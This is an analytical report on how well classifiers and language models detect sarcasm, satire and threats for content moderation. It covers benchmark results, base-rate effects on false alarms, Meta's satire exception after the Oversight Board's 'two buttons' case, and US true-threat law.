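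The classifiers of the time did much worse. The best of seven designs, a neural network called MIARN that looks for clashing words, reached an F1 of only 0.364 on iSarcasm, though it had scored 0.874 on tweets labelled by hashtag. It found 79% of the sarcastic tweets, but only 24% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic. Flagging every tweet would have scored 0.319, and two of the seven designs did no better.

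Part of the fall in scores comes from the base rate. On a dataset that is half sarcastic, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, so scores on balanced datasets look higher. But another classifier design fell from 0.788 on Reddit "/s" comments to 0.286 on iSarcasm, even though about a fifth of the texts were sarcastic in both datasets.

Scores on authors' labels then improved. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), by Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, reports on iSarcasmEval, a competition with 1,400 test texts in English and 1,400 in Arabic, 200 of them sarcastic in each language. The best of 43 English entries combined three pretrained language models and trained on extra sarcasm data. Its F1 was 0.605, compared with 0.348 for an ordinary BERT classifier and 0.25 for labelling every text sarcastic. The best of 32 Arabic entries scored 0.563.

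The competition also had an easier task, in which classifiers were given a sarcastic text and its author's sincere rewrite and had to identify the sarcastic one. The best entries got 87% right in English and 93% in Arabic. Content moderators never have the sincere version for comparison, so the lower scores are the ones relevant to them.

### Training on one kind of label and testing on another

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, trained three BERT-type classifiers on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. They used equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere texts, so guessing would score about 0.5. These are the F-scores of the classifiers they trained on the reader-labelled debate posts of Sarcasm Corpus V2:

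| Tested on | Who labelled the test texts | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other debate posts from the same dataset | Readers | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Tweets from iSarcasmEval | Authors | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Television dialogue | Readers | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Replies in imagined conversations | Readers | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| The same kind of replies | Authors | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

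The classifiers fell to chance on the author-labelled tweets, but the switch to authors' labels does not explain the drop. They did just as badly on reader-labelled television dialogue, and on the imagined conversations it made almost no difference whether the labels came from authors or readers.

Jang and Frassinelli attribute the fall to differences in the sarcasm. The debate posts are aggressive and deal with subjects such as abortion and gun control, whereas many of the tweets are self-deprecating and the conversations contain friendly teasing. To test this, the researchers looked at texts that only the classifier trained on the same dataset had recognised as sarcastic. Those from the debate posts contained more anger words and swear words, and those from the conversations contained more words of agreement, such as "yes" and "ok". A classifier trained on political arguments apparently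 learns the kind of sarcasm used in them.

Using readers' labels instead of authors' labels has a smaller effect. For the imagined conversations, 188 people typed replies to short scenes, such as a friend giving them a watering can when they own no plants, and only afterwards rated how sarcastic their own replies had been. Other people then rated the same replies. Classifiers trained and tested on the readers' ratings scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher than those trained and tested on the authors' ratings. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that a classifier resembles an outside observer, who has no access to the speaker's motives. Adding the scene to the classifier's input raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.03.

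### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*SarcasmBench* (2024) was an early test of whether large language models can tell if a text is sarcastic. A 2025 review by Song and colleagues cites a study in which GPT-4 roughly matched people at judging sentiment and political stance but struggled with sarcasm.

Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Sarc7* by asking what type of sarcasm a text contains. Four annotators sorted 690 lines of television dialogue into seven types (self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging and manic) or "not sarcasm". Scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of each category's F1, so rare types count as much as common ones. A fifth annotator scored 0.666 against the labels of the first four. The best of five models, Gemini 2.5, scored 0.366.

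Gemini reached that score with a prompt that asked for the emotion of the situation, then the emotion of the remark, and then whether they clashed. Ordinary step-by-step prompting raised accuracy over a plain prompt for all five models, but raised macro-F1 for only two. About half the lines aren't sarcastic, and models often answered "not sarcastic" when unsure, which helps accuracy but not the score on rare types. With step-by-step prompting, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 91% of the non-sarcastic lines but 6% of the lines of brooding sarcasm.

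Later systems divide the work among several calls to a model, known as agents. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, December 2025) describes one such system. Given the remark "I love being yelled at in meetings!", one agent rates the literal words from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and might give 0.9. Another generates a plausible situation, including who is speaking to whom and what has just happened. A third rates how people would normally feel about that situation, perhaps −0.8. The system subtracts the second rating from the first, and the large gap of 1.7 suggests sarcasm. Since exaggeration and lies can produce the same gap, another agent scores how well the remark fits a sarcastic intention. A simple statistical formula, fitted to labelled examples, uses these numbers to classify the remark as sarcastic or not.

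Another system, *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, January 2026), retrieves three sarcastic and three sincere labelled texts that resemble the text being classified, identifies what kind of sarcasm might be involved, and selects agents to suit. One agent might check background knowledge and another look for exaggeration. A final call to the model weighs their reports.

The table gives macro-F1 for all three studies. The contradiction prompt instructs the model to reason step by step and look for a conflict between the words and the intended meaning. IAC-V1 and IAC-V2 contain posts from online debates, and SemEval-2018 contains tweets.

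| Study | Model | Test set | Plain prompt | Step by step | Contradiction prompt | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Sarc7 | 0.276 | 0.314 | not tested | 0.366 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sarc7 | 0.296 | 0.247 | not tested | 0.349 |
| Inoshita and Mizuno, December 2025 | GPT-4.1-mini | IAC-V1 | 0.724 | not tested | 0.685 | 0.745 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | IAC-V2 | 0.768 | not tested | 0.775 | 0.791 |
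| | GPT-4.1-mini | SemEval-2018 | 0.698 | not tested | 0.676 | 0.714 |
| Zhou and colleagues, January 2026 | GPT-4o | Average of the same three sets and television dialogue | 0.678 | 0.557 | 0.707 | 0.777 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped in some tests and hurt in others. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 12 points, while the contradiction prompt raised it by three. The contradiction prompt lowered GPT-4.1-mini's average. Gao and colleagues found one reason for such failures in a scene where a character jokingly calls a friend a "big liar". Every model labelled the line obnoxious sarcasm, although the annotators had judged it not sarcastic. The models' written reasoning gave too much weight to exaggeration and contradiction and did not account for the light tone.

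The agent systems did better than plain prompts, but some gains are small. Inoshita and Mizuno's IAC-V1 test set has only about 200 posts, so a gain of two points is about four posts. Results also depend heavily on the setup. CAF-I, an older agent system, averages 0.768 on the three shared test sets in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, but 0.643 when Inoshita and Mizuno ran it on GPT-4.1-mini.

The higher scores also don't show that models are better at recognizing intent, because the labels in all these test sets come from readers. On the television dialogue, the two original annotators had a kappa of only 0.23 for most scenes. Such disagreement limits the accuracy a model can reach, and a model at that limit can still misjudge what authors meant.

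Language models now also label sarcasm data. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3 judge transcripts of 11,024 podcast utterances. The models disagreed on 2,884, about a quarter. Two doctoral students then judged those utterances using the audio as well and reached a kappa of 0.58. The researchers accepted the label wherever the models agreed, so errors both models made remain in the dataset.

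All the scores above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better. A newer paper, *When Models Hear What They Expect* (August 2026), tests Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before answering. It examines how such models detect sarcasm from tone of voice, a cue that written posts lack.

### Other languages and varieties of English

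Oprea and Magdy describe an experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already judged. Annotators of different nationalities disagreed more than those of the same nationality, and the Indians disagreed among themselves more than the Americans did. A model that matches the American labels may therefore be wrong by Indian readers' standards, even on the same tweets.

Newer datasets let researchers measure this. BESSTIE covers sarcasm in Australian, British and Indian English. According to *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), MultiPICo records whether each annotator found a reply ironic and whether that annotator is British, American, Irish, Australian or Indian. Researchers can score a model separately against each group's judgments instead of against a single majority judgment.

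*MuSAG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) contains 214 statements from four German satirical television shows. On the transcripts alone, Qwen3-8B had a macro-F1 of 0.833 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.817. These scores are higher than most results in English, but they don't show that German sarcasm is easier to detect, because the researchers picked statements that seemed likely to be sarcastic or clearly sincere. People did best when they could hear the speaker, whereas the models generally did best with text. The models did worse when they were also given up to 15 seconds of preceding speech.

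The Arabic texts in iSarcasmEval show a similar effect of data collection. Participants wrote the sarcastic texts on request, and Abu Farha and colleagues think these contain clearer signs of sarcasm than tweets people had posted earlier. Smaller languages have much less data. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) contains 436 texts in Yoruba, a West African language, labeled by three native speakers who know several of its dialects.

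### How a missed sarcastic remark becomes a moderation error

A moderation classifier that takes sarcasm literally can miss abuse. Gao and colleagues give "Wow, what an interesting outfit you've chosen" as an example of polite sarcasm. If a group of classmates posts it under every photo a pupil uploads, it is harassment, but each comment on its own looks like a compliment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 10% of polite sarcasm with step-by-step prompting and 33% with the emotion prompt, while a person identified 57%.

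The same literal reading can also lead a filter to remove a harmless post. One tweet in iSarcasm declares that an event never happened, that video can be faked, and that "theyve been faking the moon landings for years". Its author explained that the tweet made fun of conspiracy theorists. A misinformation filter that took the tweet literally would wrongly flag it. Satire classifiers face the same problem in whole articles.

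A sarcastic post can still be an insult, so recognising sarcasm does not settle whether the post breaks the rules. If a platform automatically excused posts that looked sarcastic, it would also excuse many sincere ones. The readers in iSarcasm called 50 of 372 sincere tweets sarcastic, or 13%. Suppose they were equally accurate on a site where 2% of posts are sarcastic, roughly the share that Khodak and colleagues found on Reddit. About nine in ten of the posts they took for sarcasm would be sincere, and some of those could be real threats.

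Whether a moderation system should predict intended or perceived sarcasm depends on the rule it enforces. Oprea and Magdy suggest that the author's intention matters for measuring opinions, while the audience's possible interpretations matter for detecting hate speech. For threats, a platform needs both, because even a joke can frighten its target. Intended labels are also harder to trust in moderation than in research, because a user who faces suspension for a threat has a strong reason to call it sarcasm, while the people who explained their tweets for iSarcasm had little reason to lie.

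## Satirical news and satirical posts: what classifiers learn to recognise

Most satire researchers download articles from ordinary news sites and from sites that publish only satire, such as The Onion, and label each article by its source. Sarcasm researchers, by contrast, have to ask authors or readers what a text means. Labelling by source produces large datasets with little effort and few wrong labels, because the editors of a satirical site intend everything on it as satire.

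The drawback is that any feature that identifies the site also identifies the correct label. In one German collection of nearly 330,000 articles, a site's own name was typically among the most common words in its articles, and satirical articles averaged 269 words against 663 for real news. A classifier could score well by relying on names, house style and length without learning anything about mockery or exaggeration. Such a classifier would be of little use on a satirical post by an ordinary user.

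For a satire detector, a false positive is a serious text flagged as satire, and a false negative is missed satire.

### A detector penalised for recognising the publisher

McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) built the German collection to study this problem in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*. It contains 320,219 articles from four news sites and 9,643 from 11 satirical sites. More than half of the satirical articles come from Der Postillon.

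McHardy and colleagues' model has three parts. A neural network converts the article into a list of numbers. A satire detector uses those numbers to predict whether the article is satire, and a publisher classifier uses them to predict which of the 15 sites it came from. Normally, training would adjust all three parts to reduce errors. The researchers reversed the signal that the publisher classifier sends back to the network, so training still adjusts the classifier to identify the site, but adjusts the network to make the site harder to identify. A weight sets how strong this penalty is.

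For comparison, they trained a detector without the penalty, froze its network, and trained a publisher classifier on the numbers the network produced. The table gives the results on test articles, in per cent.

| Model | Satire precision | Satire recall | Satire F1 | Publisher F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.8 |
| No penalty | 99.0 | 50.1 | 66.5 | 49.3 |
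| Mild penalty | 99.4 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 39.5 |
| Strong penalty | 85.0 | 42.5 | 56.6 | 0.0 |

The ordinary detector had picked up information about publishers, since the publisher classifier did clearly better than always answering "Süddeutsche Zeitung", the source of 54% of the articles. A mild penalty removed most of that advantage and lowered the detector's F1 by half a point. With or without the penalty, the detector wrongly flagged at most about five of the 32,000 real news articles in the test set but missed half of the satire. This tendency to under-flag is unsurprising because only 3% of the training articles are satirical.

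Der Postillon credits its stories to "dpo", a parody of the German news agency dpa. In one example, the ordinary detector gave most of its attention to that word, while the penalised detector ignored it and concentrated on "series of murders", which is also a weak sign of satire.

McHardy and colleagues split the articles at random, so the same 15 sites appear in training and testing. They expected the penalty to help on sites the detector had never seen, but did not test this.

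Removing publisher cues also has a limit in principle, because in this data the publisher determines the label, so numbers that held no trace of the publisher could hold no trace of the label either. The strong penalty lowered the detector's F1 by ten points, and McHardy and colleagues concluded that the two tasks share cues and cannot be entirely separated. The publisher F1 in that row is zero because the publisher classifier had started to assign most articles to one tiny satirical site, so nearly all its answers were wrong. The numbers may still have held some trace of the publisher.

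### Outlets the classifier has never seen

A simpler check is to test a classifier on outlets that were absent from its training data. McHardy and colleagues point out that an earlier English dataset used different satirical sites for training and testing but the same six news sites for both, so a classifier could learn the six news styles and label everything else satire.

In *SaRoCo*, Rogoz, Găman and Ionescu (2021) collected 55,608 Romanian articles, about half of them satirical, and used different sites, both satirical and non-satirical, for training, validation and testing. They also matched topics and years, and replaced all names with a placeholder because some satirical sites mostly mock one party's politicians.

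Their best model, a Romanian version of BERT, was 82% accurate on the validation outlets and 73% on the test outlets. It was not trained on either group, so the nine-point gap shows how much a score can depend on which outlets are in the test. On the test outlets it recognised 92.5% of the real news but only 52.5% of the satire. Ten Romanian readers who judged 200 headlines averaged 87%, compared with 68% for the model. Some headlines contain almost no evidence of whether they are satire, such as the satirical "How many pokemons did you catch today?"

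*SaRoCo* shows that detectors of its period missed about half the satire from outlets new to them. It does not replicate the German experiment, because Rogoz and colleagues neither trained a penalised detector nor measured how well theirs did on familiar outlets.

Rogoz and colleagues also examined which phrases a second, character-based model relied on. For satire these were mostly slang, insults and popular sayings, and for real news they were statistics, legal terms and formal phrases. The researchers consider such cues appropriate. On a social network the cues would be unreliable, since people also use slang and insults when they are serious.

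Removing the most obvious cues from a dataset may do little to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of 44,898 real and fake news articles. A simple classifier given only each article's subject category got a perfect score. After duplicates and source tags were removed, a classifier using only the text still had an F1 of about 0.98, 1.2 points lower than before the clean-up. The audit concludes that the shortcut is the difference in overall style between the two groups of articles, rather than any single token. Satire collections labelled by outlet can have the same problem.

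### Language models on satire in 2025 and 2026

A general language model needs no outlet-labelled training data, so it can't learn the shortcut from a particular dataset. The most detailed recent test, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026), is also in Romanian. It began with 13,873 sentences from satirical and real news sites. People had labelled each sentence individually, and placeholders hid the names. The researchers then replaced parts of the sentences with English, German, French or Italian to imitate how Romanians abroad mix languages, which produced more than 600,000 variants.

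The table compares the error rates of three language models on the mixed-language sentences with those from the earlier experiments. The models received instructions but no extra training.

| Texts | Classifier | Serious texts called satire | Satire missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German articles, familiar outlets | Detector without penalty | about 0.02% | 49.9% |
| Romanian articles, new outlets | Romanian BERT | 7.5% | 47.5% |
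| Romanian headlines, new outlets | Romanian BERT | 14.5% | 49.0% |
| The same headlines | Ten readers | 5.0% | 20.3% |
| Mixed-language Romanian sentences | GPT-5 mini | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| The same sentences | Gemma 4 31B | 40.6% | 19.1% |
| The same sentences | GPT-6 Luna | 48.5% | 10.1% |

The three language models have nearly the same macro-F1, between 0.670 and 0.695, but they make different mistakes. GPT-6 Luna misses only a tenth of the satire but labels almost half of the factual sentences as satire. GPT-5 mini's errors are more evenly divided between the two types. An operator who compared only the F1 scores would not notice this difference.

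Older models did worse when languages were mixed. RoLlama, a Romanian version of Meta's Llama, mislabelled 51% of factual sentences as satire, and 83% once random words were translated. Asking it to reason step by step made its results worse, because it treated everyday colloquial expressions as signs of satire. GPT-5 mini mislabelled between 26% and 30% of factual sentences however the researchers mixed the languages.

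Larger models did not solve the task. On 391 variants that human annotators had approved, GPT-5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.611, GPT-6.1 Sol 0.591 and GPT-6 Astra 0.583. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 0.618 as released and 0.726 after training on labelled examples. All 391 variants come from 50 original sentences, so a few unusual sentences could shift every score. The models also received each sentence without its article, which may be needed to recognise the joke.

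There is much less evidence on satire by ordinary users. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for language-model satire detection, satire versus fake news, and satire from unseen sources found two datasets of posts or comments. The searches did not specifically target users' own satirical posts, so other work may exist. The review of subjective language by Song and colleagues covers eight tasks, none of which is satire detection.

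The larger dataset, used by Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025) in *WISE*, has 20,000 items from Fakeddit, half satire and half fake news. Fakeddit is a collection of Reddit posts labelled by the forum each came from. The best of ten small trained models, MiniLM, was 87.6% accurate. Because the classes are equal in size, its false positive and false negative rates add up to about 25 percentage points. The publisher problem applies here too, because the labels come from forums just as they came from newspapers before.

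The other dataset, *Deceptive Humor* (2025), contains synthetic humorous comments based on fabricated claims, graded by how satirical they are. Older models trained on it chose the correct grade out of three 30% to 42% of the time, which is close to guessing. One model rated a comment describing nudity as "the new immunity booster" barely satirical, although its label was "high satire". Since the comments are synthetic, the scores are weak evidence of how well classifiers handle what real users write.

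Telling satire from false news is hard because the two can look the same. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a tool for spotting viral misinformation, notes that both tend to have strong emotion, villains and claims that nobody can disprove. The tool marks ironic texts as uncertain but cannot tell whether they are satire or false news. The paper describes this as a limit of any classifier that has access only to the wording and not to the author's intent.

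### The "two buttons" meme

Deciding whether a post is satire can require a lot of context, as one moderation case shows. On 24 December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man can't decide which of two red buttons to press. The user put a Turkish flag over the man's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

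According to the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision, one moderator thought the comment was hate speech, and another thought it broke a rule against cruel and insensitive content. Meta, then called Facebook, removed it under the cruel and insensitive content rule. When the user appealed, the company decided that the hate speech rule was the right one, but did not tell the user. It based this decision on the second button, which called Armenians terrorists because of their ethnicity, and did not consider the first button a violation.

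Two exceptions could have allowed the comment. The published one let users share someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, if they made their intent clear. Meta argued that the sweating man might be condemning the two statements or embracing them. The satire exception was not in the public rules. It covered content that used irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions", especially on political, religious or social issues. Meta had dropped a wider exception for humour, partly because it had found no definition of "funny" that it could apply at scale, but had kept the one for satire.

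The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reversed the removal in 2021. The majority judged the cartoon as a whole. People use this meme to expose contradictions, and here the flag marked both statements as those of the Turkish government, which was denying the genocide while justifying it. The user had also put a "thinking face" emoji, often used sarcastically, before the meme. The majority therefore relied mainly on the exception for condemning hate speech, and added that the satire exception could also apply. A minority thought the user might have agreed with the statements. It held that satire may be ambiguous but must make clear whether it attacks a government or the victims of a genocide.

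A text classifier would have had little chance of recognising this post as satire. The offending sentence is hate speech on its own, and readers need the drawing, the flag, the history of the meme and some knowledge of Turkish politics to see that it is satirical.

The Board told Meta to publish the satire exception and to give moderators the time and local knowledge to apply it. Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide* (2023) records that in June 2021 the company promised to add satire to its public rules and to give its regional and specialist teams a new framework for judging it. Meta said it could not immediately extend this to ordinary moderators, since more referrals could slow reviews and compete with more serious cases. Its *Q2 + Q3 2021 Quarterly Update on the Oversight Board* (2021) reported that the framework was finished and that Meta expected to publish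 the rule by the end of that year.

The satire exception is now part of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, formerly its hate speech policy. It allows otherwise violating content only if the author satirises the violating parts, or attributes them to someone else, in order to ridicule or criticise them. The copy of 25 November 2026 has the same wording as the version from before the name change. The exception puts less weight on the author's general purpose than the definition Meta gave the Board, and more on how the author uses the offending words. The "two buttons" comment would qualify if the flag attributes the statements to Turkey, the point on which the Board split.

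The related exception for condemning hate speech used to require people to "clearly indicate their intent", but now the intention only has to be clear. This is closer to the majority's view that satire loses its effect if its author has to announce it.

Users can also explain themselves when they appeal. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* dates this feature to August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram. Meta added it in response to the Board's recommendation to let users say that a post was satire. An explanation helps a reviewer who doesn't know the meme, but an abuser can claim satire just as easily.

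### Which mistake costs more

A platform that applies a satire exception can leave up real abuse by treating it as satire, or it can wrongly remove satire and silence the criticism in it.

Suppose 1,000 posts contain language that breaks a hate speech rule, and 50 of them are satire. If GPT-5 mini had the same error rates on these posts as on the Romanian sentences, it would exempt 34 of the satirical posts, but also 264 abusive ones. GPT-6 Luna would exempt 45 satirical posts and 461 abusive ones. These figures are rough, and the actual error rates on hate speech could be quite different, but a low base rate has the same effect here as it does for sarcasm.

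The best argument for protecting satire first is that critics often have to repeat the words they attack. A rule against those words can therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect, as a majority of the Oversight Board said of a comment that supported Armenians. The harm is greater where other outlets for criticism are closed, and the Board noted that Turkey has prosecuted people for speaking about the Armenian genocide. Appeals correct such errors slowly, and this comment had been down for more than two months when the Board took the case.

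The argument for stopping abuse first is based on its effect on readers. A descendant of genocide survivors sees the sentence about terrorists whatever the author meant, and the minority thought that such statements could increase the risk of discrimination and violence. The experts and comedians Meta consulted in 2021 said that humour can be an effective way to spread hateful ideas. A generous exception for satire also attracts abuse, because anyone can copy a meme format, and a classifier that relies on surface style would treat the copy as satire.

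The first argument is stronger when a post mocks a government or a public figure, and the second is stronger when it mocks a private person or an ethnic group. Meta's consultations led to a similar test, that true satire does not "punch down", and the published exception also depends on what the author is mocking. A model that enforces the exception therefore has to identify the target, which is a different task from separating satire from news.

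*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) tests how accurately language models name the person, event or phenomenon being satirised in articles from The Onion and its Australian counterpart, The Betoota Advocate. Another model grades their answers from 1 to 5. All 1,000 articles are satire, so the test can't show how often a model would find a satirical target in a sincerely abusive post.

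## Threat-detection experiments: high scores on rare events

"I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" is literally a death threat, but hardly anyone would report it to the police. As with sarcasm, annotators can judge by what the author intended or how a reader would take the sentence, and with threats they can also use the literal wording. Published threat detectors score very well on their own test data, but that data contains a far higher proportion of threats than ordinary traffic does, and few of the jokes and exaggerations that look like threats.

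### Literal wording and "true threats"

The First Amendment protects most speech but not "true threats", so American courts have had to separate real threats from speech that only sounds threatening. In 1966 an 18-year-old named Watts told a discussion group at a Washington rally that he would refuse to be drafted. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he added, "the first man I want to get in my sights" was President Lyndon B. Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969), calling the remark political hyperbole. It relied on the setting of a political debate, the "if" in the sentence, and the crowd's laughter, which a transcript of his words would not show.

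The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), concerns what the speaker knew. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and opened a new account each time she blocked him. Some were banal ("Good morning sweetheart") and others hostile ("Staying in cyber life is going to kill you"). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the word "true" in "true threats" excludes jests and hyperbole, such as "I am going to kill you for showing up late", and that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it.

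To convict, prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his messages as threatening violence. Colorado had been required to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, so the Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back.

Recklessness depends on what the speaker was aware of, which can differ between two people who send the same words. In a separate opinion that FindLaw reproduces, Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a high school student who sends a classmate violent song lyrics. She also warned that outsiders can misread the language of religious and cultural minorities. To find out what the student understood, an investigator would look at earlier messages, the classmate's replies and what the student did next. A classifier that receives only the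 lyrics can at best estimate how a reader would take them. That estimate may be enough for a platform, which can remove posts that the First Amendment protects from prosecution.

Research labels usually follow the reader's view too. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (Chen, Beland and colleagues, 2025), three trained coders judged each of 30,000 posts from Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and a forum for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. They counted "I am going to kill you" as violent even if the author lived on the other side of the world, because the words could still cause psychological harm. They did not count news reports of violence, satire or jokes. A call for the United States to invade Canada did not count from an ordinary user but could have counted from the president, so the same words can get different labels depending on who wrote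 them.

The coders disagreed on 676 posts, for example over hypothetical scenarios, jokes, and metaphors such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate. Only 243 posts got a majority for "violent". These numbers and the Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 imply that all three coders called about 200 posts violent, and that only one coder did so for about 630 others. Measured against the majority, an individual coder therefore wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the harmless posts, and the majority agreed with only about half of a coder's flags.

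### The Monash experiment: 915 threats

Genuine threats are hard to collect. For *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) assembled 915 at Monash University in Australia, 606 from a hate speech dataset and 309 from a corpus of written threats. They made six collections by adding 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 other texts, either from the same hate speech dataset or from a different one. They trained on 90% of each collection and tested on the remaining 10%.

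The researchers fine-tuned three open language models with 7 billion parameters each by training them further on the labelled texts. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them. The table shows accuracy and F1 in per cent, with the accuracy of a program that never reports a threat for comparison.

| Non-threats | Their source | Never reports a threat: accuracy | Gemma: accuracy / F1 | Mistral: accuracy / F1 | Llama-2: accuracy / F1 |
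|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Same hate speech dataset | 52 | 75.5 / 74.6 | 92.2 / 91.6 | 93.2 / 92.8 |
| 1,000 | Different dataset | 52 | 80.7 / 78.1 | 95.8 / 95.6 | 95.3 / 95.0 |
| 5,000 | Same hate speech dataset | 85 | 87.8 / 56.6 | 95.1 / 83.8 | 94.6 / 81.4 |
| 5,000 | Different dataset | 85 | 91.6 / 71.3 | 95.8 / 86.6 | 97.0 / 89.8 |
| 10,000 | Same hate speech dataset | 92 | 94.0 / 57.1 | 97.3 / 83.8 | 98.3 / 89.6 |
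| 10,000 | Different dataset | 92 | 97.2 / 82.7 | 98.3 / 89.6 | 98.1 / 88.8 |

With 10,000 non-threats, every method that Nguyen and colleagues tried exceeded 91% accuracy, including some that barely detected threats. One older method, which represents each text by numbers derived from its words, reached 91.5% accuracy in the fifth collection with an F1 of 6%. Judging from the published scores, it found three of the 95 threats in the test data. The researchers then repeated the threats in the training data until there were as many threats as non-threats. This raised the number of threats found to 42, but accuracy fell to 85% because the method also raised 112 false alarms.

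The language models did much better. The scores imply that Llama-2 found 82 of the same 95 threats and raised six false alarms on 997 other texts. Its recall was 86%, its precision 93% and its false positive rate 0.6%. Because the test contained only 95 threats, the true recall could plausibly be between 78% and 92%.

The false positive rate is probably lower than a platform would see, because the non-threats were easy to classify. They were random samples of texts that the original datasets classed as not hateful, and nobody deliberately added jokes, hyperbole or lyrics. A few of them could also be real threats, since a text can threaten a neighbour without attacking any group.

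In half of the collections, all the non-threats came from a different source than the threats, so a classifier could score well by recognising the source, as with satire that researchers label by outlet. In the largest collections, Gemma's F1 was 57% when the non-threats came from the dataset that had supplied two thirds of the threats. Changing only the non-threats, to texts from elsewhere, raised it to 83% and raised the score of a simple word-counting method from 32% to 60%. The second set of non-threats may also have resembled threats less. Llama-2's score hardly moved, so it may have relied less on such differences. However, even in the other collections, a classifier could have recognised the 309 texts from the threat corpus by their source, because no harmless texts came from that corpus.

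### Twenty threats on a Korean forum

An earlier experiment used a general language model with written instructions. After a stabbing near Sillim station in Seoul in 2023, about 430 posts threatening murder appeared on Korean sites within a month. Kwon and Kim (2024), in *Efficacy of Utilizing Large Language Models to Detect Public Threat Posted Online*, collected the titles of 20 threatening posts, along with 500 safe titles from the forum DC Inside. They defined a public threat in the prompt as advance notice of an attack in a public place, and instructed the model to answer only "threat" or "safe". Each trial mixed 10 of the threats with 40 randomly chosen safe titles.

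GPT-4 correctly classified 97.9% of the safe titles and 100% of the threats. Google's PaLM 2 scored 96.5% and 100%, and GPT-3.5 scored 81.5% and 99.2%. All three models are now several generations old. The paper gives the number of trials as both 25 and 30, though only 25 fits the reported averages. Its discussion also lists GPT-4's accuracy on threats as 96.5%, which is PaLM 2's figure for safe titles.

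Twenty threats are too few to establish a recall of 100%. A model with true recall p catches all 20 with probability p²⁰. At p = 0.86 that probability is still 5%, so a model that misses one threat in seven could have produced this result. The 95% lower bound on GPT-4's recall is therefore about 86%, or between 83% and 84% with the common two-sided methods. Repeating the trial 25 times does not help, because it reuses the same 20 titles.

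Kwon and Kim also ran a statistical test, and all three models passed, but the test was weak. It compared a model's average score per trial with a perfect score and counted the model as accurate unless the difference was significant. GPT-3.5 labelled nearly one in five safe titles as threats, yet it passed with a test statistic of 1.37, well below the cut-off of 3.84. If the researchers had used the totals from all 25 trials instead of the averages, the statistic would have been 25 times larger and GPT-3.5 would have failed.

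Most of the reproduced threats are explicit, naming a place and often a time and a weapon, like the title announcing a bombing at Incheon airport at eight o'clock. However, one title mentions "today's" stabbing notice by a slightly unhinged exam student, which reads like a comment on somebody else's threat. The scoring rewarded a model for flagging it, even though quoting a threat is different from making one.

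### From the test set to a platform

GPT-4's precision falls sharply when threats are rare. On the full collection of 20 threats and 500 safe titles, its error rates would give 20 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, a precision of about 66%. If one post in 10,000 were a threat, a million posts would contain 100 threats. At the same error rates, GPT-4 would catch all 100 but also flag 2.1% of the other posts, about 21,000. Its precision would be about 0.5%, and moderators would open about 210 false alarms for every threat.

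At the error rates from the Monash test, Llama-2 would catch 86 of the 100 threats but raise about 6,000 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 93% to 1.4%.

For half of its alerts to be correct, GPT-4 could raise only 100 false alarms among the 999,900 other posts, even if it caught all 100 threats. That is a false positive rate of 0.01%. Its measured rate was 210 times this limit, and the rate for Chen's trained coders, about 0.7%, was about 70 times the limit.

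Neither experiment was large enough to show whether a classifier meets that standard. To establish with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs to see no false alarms in about 30,000 harmless posts. Kwon and Kim had 500, and the largest Monash test had about 1,000.

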